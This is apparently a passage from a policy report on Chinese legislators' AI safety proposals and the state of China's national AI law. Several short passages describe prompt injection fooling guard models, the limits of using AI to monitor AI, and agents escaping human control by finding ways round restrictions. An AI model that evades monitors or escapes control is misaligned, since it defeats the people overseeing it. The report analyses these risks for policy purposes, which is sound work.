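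His remedy was *yi mo zhi mo*, or using models to keep models in check. Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) translates the phrase as "using AI to secure AI". A security model might check whether a user has the right to see an answer before the main model sends it, or inspect an agent's next step before the agent takes it. It could understand requests that a list of forbidden words would miss and work much faster than human reviewers.

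However, the guard is also a language model and can make the same kinds of mistakes. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads, and these may fool the guard as well as the model. Companies would still need ordinary limits on access. For example, an agent with no connection to the payment system cannot send money even if its guard fails.

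Zhou asked for policies to support leading companies that offer complete "security + AI" products. He also wanted those companies to head an alliance with suppliers, research institutes and customers. The members would share technical results and test products among themselves, then sell the successful ones more widely.

At a forum in Tianjin that May, he warned that a hallucinating agent could send an important email by mistake or halt a production line, according to Global Times' Chinese technology site. This is hard to reconcile with his request in March for leniency towards large models and "related products and services", which include agents. A false sentence in a chat does little harm if a person checks it, but an agent may act on it before anyone reads it. His request covered both chatbots and agents, though his two positions would be consistent if regulators were lenient with chatbots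 and strict with agents. He did not say how to tell a tolerable mistake from a dangerous one, beyond naming the fields where accuracy matters most.

In March 2026 Zhou warned of "hacker agents", according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Such an agent could search a network for weak points, write code to exploit one, and try another if the first attempt failed. A criminal could run many at once. Zhou again wanted defenders to respond with their own AI.

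His views are mostly consistent across the three years. He wants Chinese companies to develop AI quickly, attributes most of the danger to attackers and careless installation, and expects better AI to protect people from both. His 2024 remark about controlling strong AI is an exception, because a guard model would be little help against an AI more capable than the guard. The reports of his 2025 proposals mention AGI only as something that hallucination may help developers achieve.

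### Qi Xiangdong's subsidies and guardrails

Qi's 2024 proposal was titled "Innovating in 'AI + security' to protect Chinese-style modernisation". He told reporters that AI posed three dangers. It could worsen existing threats such as leaks and fraud. It could make networks easier to attack and harder to defend, because people who knew nothing about code could become hackers while professional groups improved their methods. It could also be used in weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

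He proposed measures on supply, demand and talent. On the supply side, large companies in each industry would form teams with security companies to develop products for real settings, such as tools that detect intrusions or find software flaws. To raise demand, the state would support "AI + security" as it had supported electric vehicles. A special fund would give developers grants, cheap loans or research projects. Successful laboratories and companies would receive rewards, and customers would receive subsidies for using the products. Companies and universities would train specialists together.

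Subsidising buyers is reasonable on economic grounds, because an organisation that considers only its own losses may spend too little on protection. When hackers steal a hospital's records, for example, the patients suffer too. But security products are harder for buyers to judge than electric cars, since few customers can tell whether a product would stop a serious attack. Without independent tests, the state might pay for many products that do little. None of Qi's three remedies would address autonomous weapons.

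In 2025, as organisations quickly connected models to important systems after DeepSeek's success, Qi warned that an attack on a model inside a smart city or a factory's controls could stop services, halt production and expose data. Ouyang (2025) reported in *AI advance prompting security safeguards* that he wanted mandatory compliance requirements for large models and data security, so that companies knew what they had to do. He also wanted companies to have regular "health checks" on their networks and data, and he repeated his request for a special fund.

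A health check would probably find more everyday faults than a pre-launch inspection, because systems change after launch. For example, a company may install a safe model in January and connect it to its payroll in June. The effect of the compliance rules would depend on their contents, which Ouyang's article does not give.

By March 2026 many Chinese users were rushing to install an open-source agent that could operate their computers, which they called "raising the lobster" after the program's red lobster icon. According to AI Safety in China, Qi warned that as AI gained "superhuman" abilities and more permissions, it could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier to carry out. Even a moderately capable agent can do a lot of damage if its owner has given it every password. Security engineers know how to reduce that risk, but nobody has solved the harder problem of controlling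 an agent that is better than its supervisors at finding ways round restrictions.

Qi called for "safety guardrails" before problems appeared. Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026) lists his three priorities as dedicated security protection, a complete data security system, and practical skill in fighting attacks. These would help with stolen data and excessive permissions, but they do not include research into how an AI forms its goals or whether it would accept correction.

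Qi's warning was also close to the official line that month. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, stressed at his press appearance that AI must remain under people's control. The remark is therefore weak evidence that Qi holds an unusual view, though he may well believe what he said.

### Fraud, fake video and wrong answers

Proposals on deepfakes come from people in many more lines of work. Before the 2025 session, Fu Jing, a Chinese financial reporter, counted nearly ten deputies and members with suggestions on AI-made fake news, the spread of AI video, fraud or infringement of people's rights. Li Dongsheng, an NPC deputy who heads the electronics maker TCL, wanted platforms to require users to label deepfake video and audio when they post it, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). Lei Jun of Xiaomi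 reportedly asked that year for tighter control of AI that imitates faces and voices. Fake clips of his own voice had spread online the previous autumn.

Labels help viewers who might otherwise mistake an invented speech for a real one. They do little against fraud, because a swindler will not label a fake and may never post it on a platform. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee of a multinational company transferred about HK$200 million after a video call where everyone else was a deepfake. A labelling rule for social media would not have prevented that loss, though checking the request through a known telephone number might have.

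Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from the state-owned carrier China Telecom, addressed fraud and malicious code in 2026. AI Safety in China reports his claim that AI-written code and live voice imitation were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 percent. He wanted dedicated legislation and, like Zhou and Qi, more use of AI in defence.

The figure is hard to believe as a general rate. Qi-Anxin's magazine cites an experiment in which AI raised the success rate of phishing emails from 0.69 percent to 20.9 percent, still far below 100 percent. It also cites a survey by the antivirus company McAfee in which 77 percent of people targeted by AI voice scams lost money. Zong may have been describing an especially convincing kind of call, or a test under favourable conditions. Even a far lower rate would be serious for a telephone company, which carries the calls and might be able to detect some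 of them.

Other proposers were concerned about errors that AI models make without anyone intending to deceive. Liu Zhongjun, an NPC deputy and orthopaedic surgeon at a Beijing hospital, told Global Times in 2025 that doctors already used AI to write reports and analyse images, and that its accuracy had to be guaranteed. Accuracy can't be strictly guaranteed, but a hospital could require tests on its own patients' records and a doctor's signature on every result. Liu's request need not conflict with Zhou's, because Zhou admitted that hallucinations were dangerous in this kind of work.

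Zhang Qin, a CPPCC member who works for the state broadcaster CCTV, had raised a different content risk in 2024. She feared that models trained on Western material would erase Chinese culture, and cited a ChatGPT answer that put two famous poems in the wrong classical form. According to Yu, Zhang wanted CCTV to lead the collection of training data on traditional culture, and asked the education ministry to train people who understand both that culture and AI. A poetry mistake is weak evidence that a culture is at risk, but good Chinese training data was scarce.

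### Miao Wei's sandbox and emergency drills

Miao Wei, the former industry minister, made the suggestions that differ most from those of the security companies. In a long People's Daily article during the 2026 session, he called for stronger legal and ethical frameworks, regulatory sandboxes and a system for handling AI emergencies, according to AI Safety in China.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. For example, a city might let a medical assistant work in three clinics for six months, with a doctor checking each answer. The company and the regulator can see what goes wrong, which helps the regulator work out a sensible rule before writing one for the whole country. A sandbox works less well for dangers that are rare or appear only on a large scale. A trial in three clinics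 will probably not reveal a fault that harms one patient in a million, and a capable agent might behave differently outside the trial.

Miao's emergency system would involve several departments and include regular drills. If attackers gained control of a model that hospitals, banks and local governments all relied on, officials would have to decide within hours who could order a shutdown, what would replace the model, and what to tell the public. A drill would show whether the right people had the authority and technical means to act, and might also reveal that some organisations could no longer work without the model.

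Miao was the only one to plan for prevention failing, while all the other remedies are meant to prevent an accident or an attack. A drill could therefore be useful for almost any danger, including loss of control if the scenario writers are willing to include it, though the available account does not mention such a scenario. Miao also pointed out that AI problems cross borders, and he wanted countries to cooperate on matters such as cybercrime.

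Miao's proposal was also in line with official thinking. Xi Jinping had spoken in April 2025 about monitoring AI risks, giving early warning and responding to emergencies. Miao added the practical detail. As a former minister, he probably knew that an emergency plan is of little use if the departments have never practised it together.

### Which dangers and which remedies

The table groups the requests by the danger they address and the kind of remedy they propose. Several requests fit in more than one cell. Some proposers were speaking to reporters and may not have filed anything.

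| Danger | Standard or rule | Law | Subsidy or other support | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content:** false, harmful or culturally skewed output | Zhou 2024 (evaluations); Zhou 2025 (leniency on hallucination); Liu Zhongjun 2025 (medical accuracy) | None | Zhang Qin 2024 (training data and specialists) | None |
| **Cyber:** attacks with AI or on AI, and data leaks | Zhou 2024 (built-in security); Qi 2025 (compliance rules, health checks) | Zong 2026 | Qi 2024 and 2025 (special fund); Zhou 2025 (leading companies, alliance); Zhou, Qi and Zong 2026 (AI for defence) | None |
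| **Misuse:** fraud and deepfakes | Zhou 2024 (evaluations); Li Dongsheng 2025 (labels); Lei 2025 (face and voice imitation) | Zong 2026 | Qi 2024 (special fund) | None |
| **Loss of control** | Zhang Yunquan 2026 (protocols for agents); Qi 2026 (guardrails) | None | None | None |
| **Several dangers or none named** | Miao 2026 (sandbox) | Miao 2026 (stronger legal framework) | None | Miao 2026 |

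The proposed funding is almost entirely for cyber defence. No proposal would subsidise work on loss of control, and the two proposals listed for that risk are general. Qi did not specify how his guardrails would keep a superhuman system under control, and Zhang wanted his protocols to apply to ordinary agents as well.

None of the publicised requests deals with biological misuse, the use of a model to help make a dangerous virus or toxin. Qi-Anxin published a list of twelve AI threats in March 2024 that ranges from fake video and password guessing to weapons and attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, but does not include biology or chemistry. A national standards committee included biological and chemical weapons in an AI safety framework that September, so the subject was not forbidden.

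The proposers' professions are a more likely explanation. Network security companies deal with stolen data and malicious code, and a telephone carrier deals with fraud. A virologist with a CPPCC seat might have asked for different tests. Someone may also have filed a request on biological misuse without telling the press, since officials often prefer to keep such subjects quiet.

The proposals also omit other ideas familiar from the international debate. No proposer publicly called for a licence requirement for training the most powerful models, a limit on their abilities, or a pause if tests went badly. Nobody asked the state to fund research into whether a model is deceiving its testers. Liu Qingfeng's 2024 plan included "trustworthy training", but as one item in a long list of basic research.

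### The charge of self-interest

Yu tentatively called one of Zhou's requests self-serving, and Qi-Anxin's magazine gives stronger grounds for making that charge against Qi. Its March 2024 issue describes his proposal and then advertises the company's products. The editor's opening column urges readers to consider investing in "AI + security" now. On 1 March the company had launched a package of AI security tools and an assessment service covering 17 kinds of risk. On 20 March, ten days after the CPPCC session closed, it began selling a new version of its AI security assistant to every industry.

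The assessment service is advertised as helping developers' models comply with China's rules on generative AI, among other things. A year later, Qi asked the state to impose mandatory compliance requirements, which would give more developers a reason to buy the service. In a 2024 proposal on finance, he also called for a larger share of technology spending to go to security.

Press accounts of Qi's proposal do not mention several measures that the company raised in its report on the twelve threats, though the filed text may. The company suggested that regulators consider whether researchers should delay publishing some AI results. It also expressed interest in having customers use models through a central provider that can watch for misuse, and in tracking the movement of AI hardware, software and data. These measures could reduce the danger without anyone buying a security product.

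Zhou's company, 360, could gain from both parts of his 2025 position. As a security company, it would benefit from support for guard models. Global Times' Chinese technology site reported that 360 had already trained one by the time of the Tianjin forum, drawing on 30 billion yuan of investment over ten years. 360 also develops general language models, so leniency on hallucination would protect it from penalties. In the alliance Zhou proposed, the companies leading the testing would also sell the products.

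Zhou and Qi can answer that they see the attacks before ministries and most academics do. The evidence for this is fairly good. China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025) reports that Qi-Anxin detected many attacks on DeepSeek around the Spring Festival. DeepSeek had restricted new registrations in late January and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, so the evidence does not come only from a company that sells security. Qi-Anxin had also reported in its magazine that its analysts had found state-backed groups using AI in more than ten attacks.

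The company's threat report is more restrained than advertising needs to be, and it distinguishes imagined threats from actual attacks. It rates one well-known AI password cracker as hardly better than older tools and suggests that some criminal chatbots on sale might be scams aimed at other criminals. It describes fully automatic attack systems as mostly demonstrations in early 2024 but expects usable ones within a year or two. Two years later, Zhou was warning of hacker agents. The report is less careful with some of its statistics. For example, it cites a 3,000 percent rise in deepfake fraud in 2023 without stating how common the fraud was before.

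The two men are good sources on network attacks, and a ministry would be wrong to ignore them just because they sell protection. Their experience is less useful for deciding how to spend public money or for judging dangers that do not involve hacking. The state could accept their warnings and still pay independent laboratories to test the products, and it could bar companies from assessing their own products. Zhang Qin's request for CCTV to take the lead on cultural data shows that the same conflict of interest arises outside the security business.

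### Scientists who warn of extreme risk

The Chinese researchers best known abroad for warning about extreme AI risk are not among the proposers. These researchers include the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the policy scholar Xue Lan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang and Zeng signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. None of the four appears to hold a seat in the current NPC or CPPCC National Committee. The CPPCC member named Zeng Yi is a different person, the head of China Electronics Corporation, who expressed concern in 2024 about the gap with the United States.

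Two scientists who do hold seats have written about the risks of advanced AI. Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher and CPPCC member, argued in a 2018 essay that researchers should not try to build strong AI even if it were possible, because a machine with its own mind might have no reason to serve people. Gao Wen, the NPC deputy who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on technical ways to reduce the risks of AGI, including the risk that people could not control it.

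Neither seems to have publicised a proposal on that danger. At the 2026 session, Gao said that agents needed technical norms and ethical limits, and that new technology should be neither "left unchecked" nor stifled by overregulation, Economic Daily reported. These comments, made in a discussion about agents, were much milder than the subject of his paper. He spent more of the interview on computing power and where to build data centres.

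Scientists of this rank have other ways to reach the government. Members of the national academies can send advice to senior officials, and ministries invite them onto expert committees. Xue Lan, for example, chairs the expert committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance, so he does not need a Two Sessions proposal to raise a concern about AI.

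## Proposals for a national AI law

China has no single national law on AI, and NPC deputies have submitted bills calling for one since at least 2024. Outsiders can follow this request more easily than most others, because an NPC special committee has to report on every bill.

The government had agreed in principle to an AI law before deputies filed bills asking for one. The State Council's national AI plan of 2017 aimed for a first framework of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025. A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum hosted by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

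National laws rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above the rules of individual ministries and agencies. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, are agency rules.

### What deputies and members asked for

In March 2024 Fang Yan, a lawyer, and other deputies submitted a bill for an AI law. According to *Updates on NPC Delegates’ 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2025), the bill was meant to regulate AI's development and use, and above all to protect state secrets and prevent espionage that uses AI. The published summary gives no examples, but an official could leak an internal document by pasting it into a foreign chatbot, and a foreign agency could use AI to sort stolen files. Here *anquan* means security, specifically the security of the state.

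Five bills in 2025 proposed an AI law. The best known came from Quan Heng, a Shanghai deputy and Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several colleagues. The newspaper Legal Daily described it on its front page that June, and Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarized it in English.

Quan's bill would divide uses of AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems under strict rules, systems with transparency risks, such as chatbots that people might mistake for humans, and low-risk systems. The EU's AI Act has almost the same categories. The bill also called for assessments of AI's social impact, ethical standards, and rules on liability and compensation.

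Much of the rest was industrial policy. Quan and his colleagues wanted more public investment in AI research, favourable financial policies, help training and recruiting specialists, and a strategy for international competition. They also asked for a "fault-tolerance" mechanism, which in Chinese policy usually means leniency for honest mistakes. Zhou Hongyi's proposed safe harbour for hallucinations, from the same session, had a similar purpose. None of the published points specifically addresses loss of control, though a broadly defined high-risk group might have covered a dangerous general-purpose model.

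Lü Hongbing, a CPPCC member and supervisor general of the All-China Lawyers Association, asked the state to issue administrative regulations on generative AI first, while work on broader legislation continued, according to Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025). He called this "small, fast, and agile" legislation, a common Chinese expression for short rules on a narrow problem. The State Council can issue such regulations without an NPC vote.

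Some of Lü's reasons came from legal practice. Families had asked whether former employers could lawfully make AI videos of dead relatives, and scammers had used AI to imitate the faces and voices of people's old classmates. He wanted developers to filter their training data, remove harmful material from existing models by erasing data or retraining, and have people review flagged content. His proposed regulations would centre on "socialist core values".

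Lü's copyright proposal could have cost developers the most. He thought it impractical to require permission for every work in a training set, but he wanted developers to pay royalties for commercial use.

Zong Qiang's 2026 call for dedicated legislation on fraud and malicious code was narrower than a request for an AI law, and he may have filed it as a suggestion rather than a bill. Deputies may well have submitted bills for a general AI law that March, but none seems to have attracted much press attention. The committees' year-end reports should show whether any were submitted, but publication can be slow. In February 2026, five of the previous year's reports were not yet in the Standing Committee's gazette, including the one from the committee responsible for science, though they were available elsewhere online.

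### The official answer

The Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee responded to Fang's bill at the end of 2024. It noted that the Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan already listed legislation on the "healthy development" of AI as a research project. Research projects are the lowest of the plan's three groups, for laws that need more study before anyone commits to passing them. The 2024 annual plan listed the same legislation as a backup project, so the Standing Committee could review a draft that year if one was ready.

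The committee also disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had written a "framework draft". The committee said it was doing its own research and would urge the drafters to speed up. The ministry does not appear to have published the draft, so outsiders cannot tell how complete it was.

The table follows the official wording from 2023 to late 2026.

| Date | Source | Status or wording |
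|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council annual plan | Draft AI Law listed for preparation |
| 2023 | Standing Committee five-year plan | "Healthy development" of AI, a research project |
| 2024 | State Council annual plan | Draft AI Law listed again |
| 2024 | Standing Committee annual plan | Backup project |
| March 2025 | Standing Committee work report | Strengthen legislative research on AI and other new fields |
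| May 2025 | State Council annual plan | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI" |
| May 2025 | Standing Committee annual plan | Departments to research and draft promptly, with review "as appropriate" |
| March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | Strengthen legislative research on AI |
| May 2026 | State Council annual plan | Accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development |
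| May 2026 | Standing Committee annual plan | Same instruction as in 2025 |
| November 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

The State Council's 2025 plan no longer mentioned a draft AI Law, even though deputies had submitted five bills for one two months earlier. The new wording, "legislation for the sound development of AI", could mean one statute or a series of amendments to other laws.

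Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in Legal Daily that AI legislation had not become less important or urgent. She thought the government wanted to coordinate a main AI law with narrower laws on data, algorithms and particular industries. She pointed out that projects often drop out of annual plans and return. The Stamp Tax Law, for example, was missing from some plans, but the Standing Committee still passed it.

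Zhang's examples show that an omitted project can still succeed, but she cited only projects that eventually did, so they provide little evidence of how often omitted projects fail. She had led the drafting of a scholars' version of the law, which may have made her more hopeful than an outsider would be.

The five bills of 2025 yielded less information than Fang's. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news about the AI law in the committee reports. By contrast, regulators explained the delay to deputies who asked that year for a law on the low-altitude economy, which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft. They said that the industry was still at an early stage and that other countries offered no mature experience to draw on.

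At the March 2026 session, the Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, as CGTN (2026) reported. The wording was almost the same as the year before, except that AI now had its own sentence, and AI Safety in China concluded that a comprehensive law did not look imminent. The justice minister, He Rong, went a little further at her press appearance and pledged to "accelerate research and legislation" on AI, but she gave no date. Her ministry reviews draft laws for the State Council, so her pledge matters more than one from a minister without that role.

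The State Council's and the Standing Committee's annual legislative plans both came out on 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The State Council wanted to accelerate "comprehensive" AI legislation, which sounds more like a single AI law than the 2025 wording did. But none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year was on AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Under the Standing Committee's plan, the responsible departments were to carry out research and drafting, and any review would depend on circumstances, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026).

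Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, then began to talk about the law. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) said in its 31 July headline that the NDRC would speed up the "AI Law", but the spokesman's remarks it quoted were about risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made a clearer statement on 3 November. He promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the same statement, adds that companies would get transition periods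 and sandboxes for each industry, but would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang again gave no date for a law.

The science ministry was leading the drafting in 2024, but by 2026 the NDRC was making the announcements. The NDRC may have taken over the work, or it may have mentioned the law only because it was presenting the new Five-Year Plan, as it was in November.

Because of Fang's bill, the public learned from the committee's report which ministry was drafting the law and how far it had got. Repeated bills may also have helped to keep the law on the agenda, as they have with other laws, but the Party's leadership had its own reasons to keep it there. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a regulatory system for AI safety, which would have kept officials working on regulation even without deputies' bills. The bills do not seem to have affected the pace.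 The State Council began work before the first bill, stopped naming the draft law just after deputies submitted five more, and returned to a "comprehensive" law in a year when deputies pressed less for it.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025, with the national AI law still pending, the Standing Committee amended the 2017 Cybersecurity Law to add Article 20, a short provision on AI. In it, the state undertakes to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The state also promises to encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity, which Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong had been requesting for years.

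AI Safety in China noted that Article 20 belongs to a chapter on state support and creates no new binding duties for developers. A company that ignored a dangerous fault in its model would not break the article, because its requirements apply to the government. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was more positive, telling Legal Daily that the amendment gives a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. The two views are compatible, since an agency that writes binding rules on AI risk can now cite a national law that requires the state to monitor such risk.

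The same method can produce more detailed law for specific uses of AI. In August 2026 the Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that included a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

### What the scholars' drafts contain on frontier risk

Legal scholars have written full drafts of an AI law, which are easier to assess than bills known only from summaries. The drafts have no official status, though their lead drafters also advise on AI policy. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, published the first in August 2023. The draft would require a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds. This went further than any publicised proposal at the Two Sessions.

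Zhang Linghan's group published the second draft in March 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). The draft would require developers and providers to keep their products safe, assess and explain the risks, and set up human supervision and audits. It gives special attention to "critical AI", its term for systems that need closer supervision.

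Some of its articles could be useful against severe risks. Article 16 would allow provincial or national AI regulators to put another operator in charge of a computing centre if serious risks arose there. The purpose is to keep the centre running, but regulators could also use this power to intervene if a company lost control of a model running there. Article 8 encourages but does not require developers to build in restrictions that stop users from breaking the law. These restrictions would cover someone who asks a model for help with a toxin.

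None of the draft's general principles mentions loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. The draft also promotes AI as well as regulating it. Article 17 commits the state to support work on foundation models and a basic theory of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which the translators render as "general purpose artificial intelligence (AGI)". Zhu Songchun and Liu Qingfeng have different ideas of what AGI is, but either could have cited that sentence in a request for funds.

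The lead drafters have since written more directly about extreme risks. In late 2025 Zhou Hui and Zhang published an article in *Science* with other legal experts and people from industry, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, they wrote that Chinese rules mainly bind companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open release of models. They thought this had helped innovation, but warned that people could misuse open models in ways that created "extreme risks". They recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most capable ("frontier") models and better evidence from developers that their safety measures work. The article matters partly because its recommendations would apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release their model weights for free.

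### One statute or many smaller rules

Quan's bill proposed a single law because existing laws each cover only part of AI. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law deal with data, and local regulations like Shanghai's rank too low to govern systems used nationwide. Zhang makes a related argument about liability. If a medical model gives a fatal answer, the hospital, the company that adapted the model and the company that trained it may blame one another. A national law could set out how courts should divide the loss, which a ministry's filing rules do not.

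Companies might also prefer one law to many overlapping rules. The *Science* article proposed a consolidated law as one way to simplify them. In October 2026, law scholars at Zhejiang University published another draft, which sets out users' rights and tries to address companies' complaints. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), companies had complained of duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on smaller businesses. A new law could help companies if it replaced several existing rules, but it would hamper them if it only added more.

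Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, thinks a comprehensive law is "by no means the best path". In the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), he argues that people may need ten years to understand what a new technology does, and that AI changes too quickly for a law to keep up. He treats the EU as a warning because it passed its AI Act early, still has trouble applying the rules for high-risk uses, and will find them hard to change. Other countries had earlier copied the EU's data protection law, but by the time their versions took effect, the EU had started to question its own rules.

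Yao would rather revise the existing rules often. Nearly 800 models had completed official filing under the 2023 rules on generative AI, and he suggested that officials consider whether the filing system needed reform. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator enforced those rules by announcing penalties against AI services that lacked security assessments or safeguards. It had opened investigations into three companies that went back online without approval after it ordered them to stop.

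Zhi also favours rules for particular fields first, and then a national law when conditions allow. He argues that a law covering hospitals, cars and chatbots at once might contain only vague principles, while court cases and local experiments can show what works. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) presents this sequence as China's approach. That October, *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Outlook, described local AI laws as a way of scouting ahead for future safety regulation.

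According to Zhi, the right time for a national AI law depends on how well lawmakers understand AI's development, its uses in industry and how well existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but nobody can say exactly when China will have met them, so they could justify waiting for decades if the technology keeps changing.

A law does not have to specify every technical detail, which weakens the argument about speed. Dai Xin of Peking University's law school told Legal Daily that legislators should concentrate on a framework that names the values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, and states which body decides what and by what procedure. Ministries could then update the details without going back to the legislature. But they would also make most of the difficult choices, and the law itself might be as vague as Zhi fears.

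Agencies are already making some of those choices. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidelines on data for AI, which ITHome (2026) reproduced. Under the draft, companies could train models on lawfully obtained data if they broke no contract and infringed nobody's rights. They could reduce or avoid liability for harmful output by citing reasonable steps they had taken to prevent it. The draft encourages AI companies to pay for good data, which is weaker than the royalties Lü wanted. The draft law that Zhang's group had written was more generous to developers. It would let them train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if they named the source and did not unreasonably harm the owner.

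Rules for particular fields are a poor fit for frontier models. A rule on medical AI or self-driving cars governs one use, but a model that can find flaws in software might help an attacker in any industry. It could also do damage before its developer sells it. The 2023 rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. A national law could regulate development as well as use, as the permits in Zhou Hui's draft would have done. The published summaries of the deputies' bills do not mention such a measure.

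## Whether the proposals reached national policy

An NPC committee must respond to every bill proposing an AI law, so outsiders can read its view. For most other AI proposals, outsiders can only compare the request with what the state later did. A match doesn't prove that the proposal had influence, because officials follow the same news as the proposers and may have reached the same idea on their own.

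### Four tests of influence

A proposal has a good claim to have shaped a policy if:

1. it came before the policy, early enough for the drafters to use it;
2. the policy shares something specific with it, such as an unusual phrase or a particular design;
3. no earlier official document already explains the policy;
4. an official reply, or someone who drafted the policy, credits the proposal.

By the time deputies arrive in Beijing in March, officials have already written the premier's work report and the draft of any Five-Year Plan. Deputies can win small changes during the session, but a request they first make then is unlikely to produce a whole passage. Proposals from 2023 to 2025 therefore had a much better chance of influencing the 15th Five-Year Plan than those made in March 2026.

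Official credit would be the best evidence that a proposal reached national policy. The deputies law entitles Liu Qingfeng to a reply to each of his suggestions, and Zhu Songchun and Zhou Hongyi should have received replies to any proposals that passed the CPPCC's screening. One of these replies could overturn a conclusion based on dates and wording. A lack of official credit proves little, though, because Chinese policy documents rarely name the people whose ideas they use.

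### AGI in the Politburo's statement and the Five-Year Plan

National plans paid little attention to AGI before ChatGPT. The State Council's 2017 AI plan and later documents rarely mention general systems, according to Heide's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*.

The Politburo, the group of two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, met to discuss the economy on 28 April 2023, about eight weeks after Zhu's proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) reports that the meeting "called for attaching importance to artificial general intelligence", for conditions that encourage innovation, and for warding off risks. This took up one sentence of a long readout that also covered electric cars, housing, local government debt and jobs for migrant workers.

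Xinhua's account describes the occasion as an ordinary economic meeting, and South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* also places the statement at the Politburo's quarterly discussion of the economy. AI Safety in China later called it a "study session" instead, a meeting where the Politburo hears a lecture on one subject. A study session on AGI would have shown much greater interest than one sentence from an economic meeting does.

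Zhu's proposal came eight weeks before the Politburo's statement and used the same Chinese term, but they have little else in common. The Politburo did not announce a programme, and it mentioned risks, which do not appear in the news report on Zhu's proposal. Eight weeks is also very little time for a proposal to influence the Politburo, since ministries often take three months just to reply to one. Someone may have passed Zhu's ideas to the leadership privately, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the proposal and the statement.

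Investors had to guess what the leaders meant by AGI. A broker's note published the same day defined it as a machine that thinks like a person and can do many kinds of work. But the note advised investors to follow smart cars, home appliances, buildings and elderly care over the long term, which fits "general-purpose AI" better than that definition. It also mentions a statement of 3 April in which the science ministry described its AI planning office and a set of major AI projects, so the ministry was already working on AI when the Politburo met.

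The term then disappeared from the main national documents for almost three years. The 2024 work report introduced AI+ but had nothing specific on AGI, large models or basic AI research, according to AI Safety in China. Liu presented his AGI plan at the same session. His measures for using AI in factories, cars and schools resemble AI+, but the premier's staff had already chosen that programme.

Senior officials also had other ways to learn about large models. The head of the NDRC visited four Beijing developers shortly before the 2024 session, and Premier Li Qiang visited two of them, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two days after it closed. Developers who could speak to the premier directly had little need to file suggestions. Neither list of visits includes Liu's company or Zhu's institute.

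The 2025 work report named large models, AI-equipped phones and computers, and robots. On 25 April that year the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018, as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes. Xi Jinping spoke about chips, software, applications and risk. AI Safety in China found no specific reference to AGI or generative AI in the readout. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public. Xinhua reported that a separate Politburo meeting on the economy the same day called for faster work on AI+.

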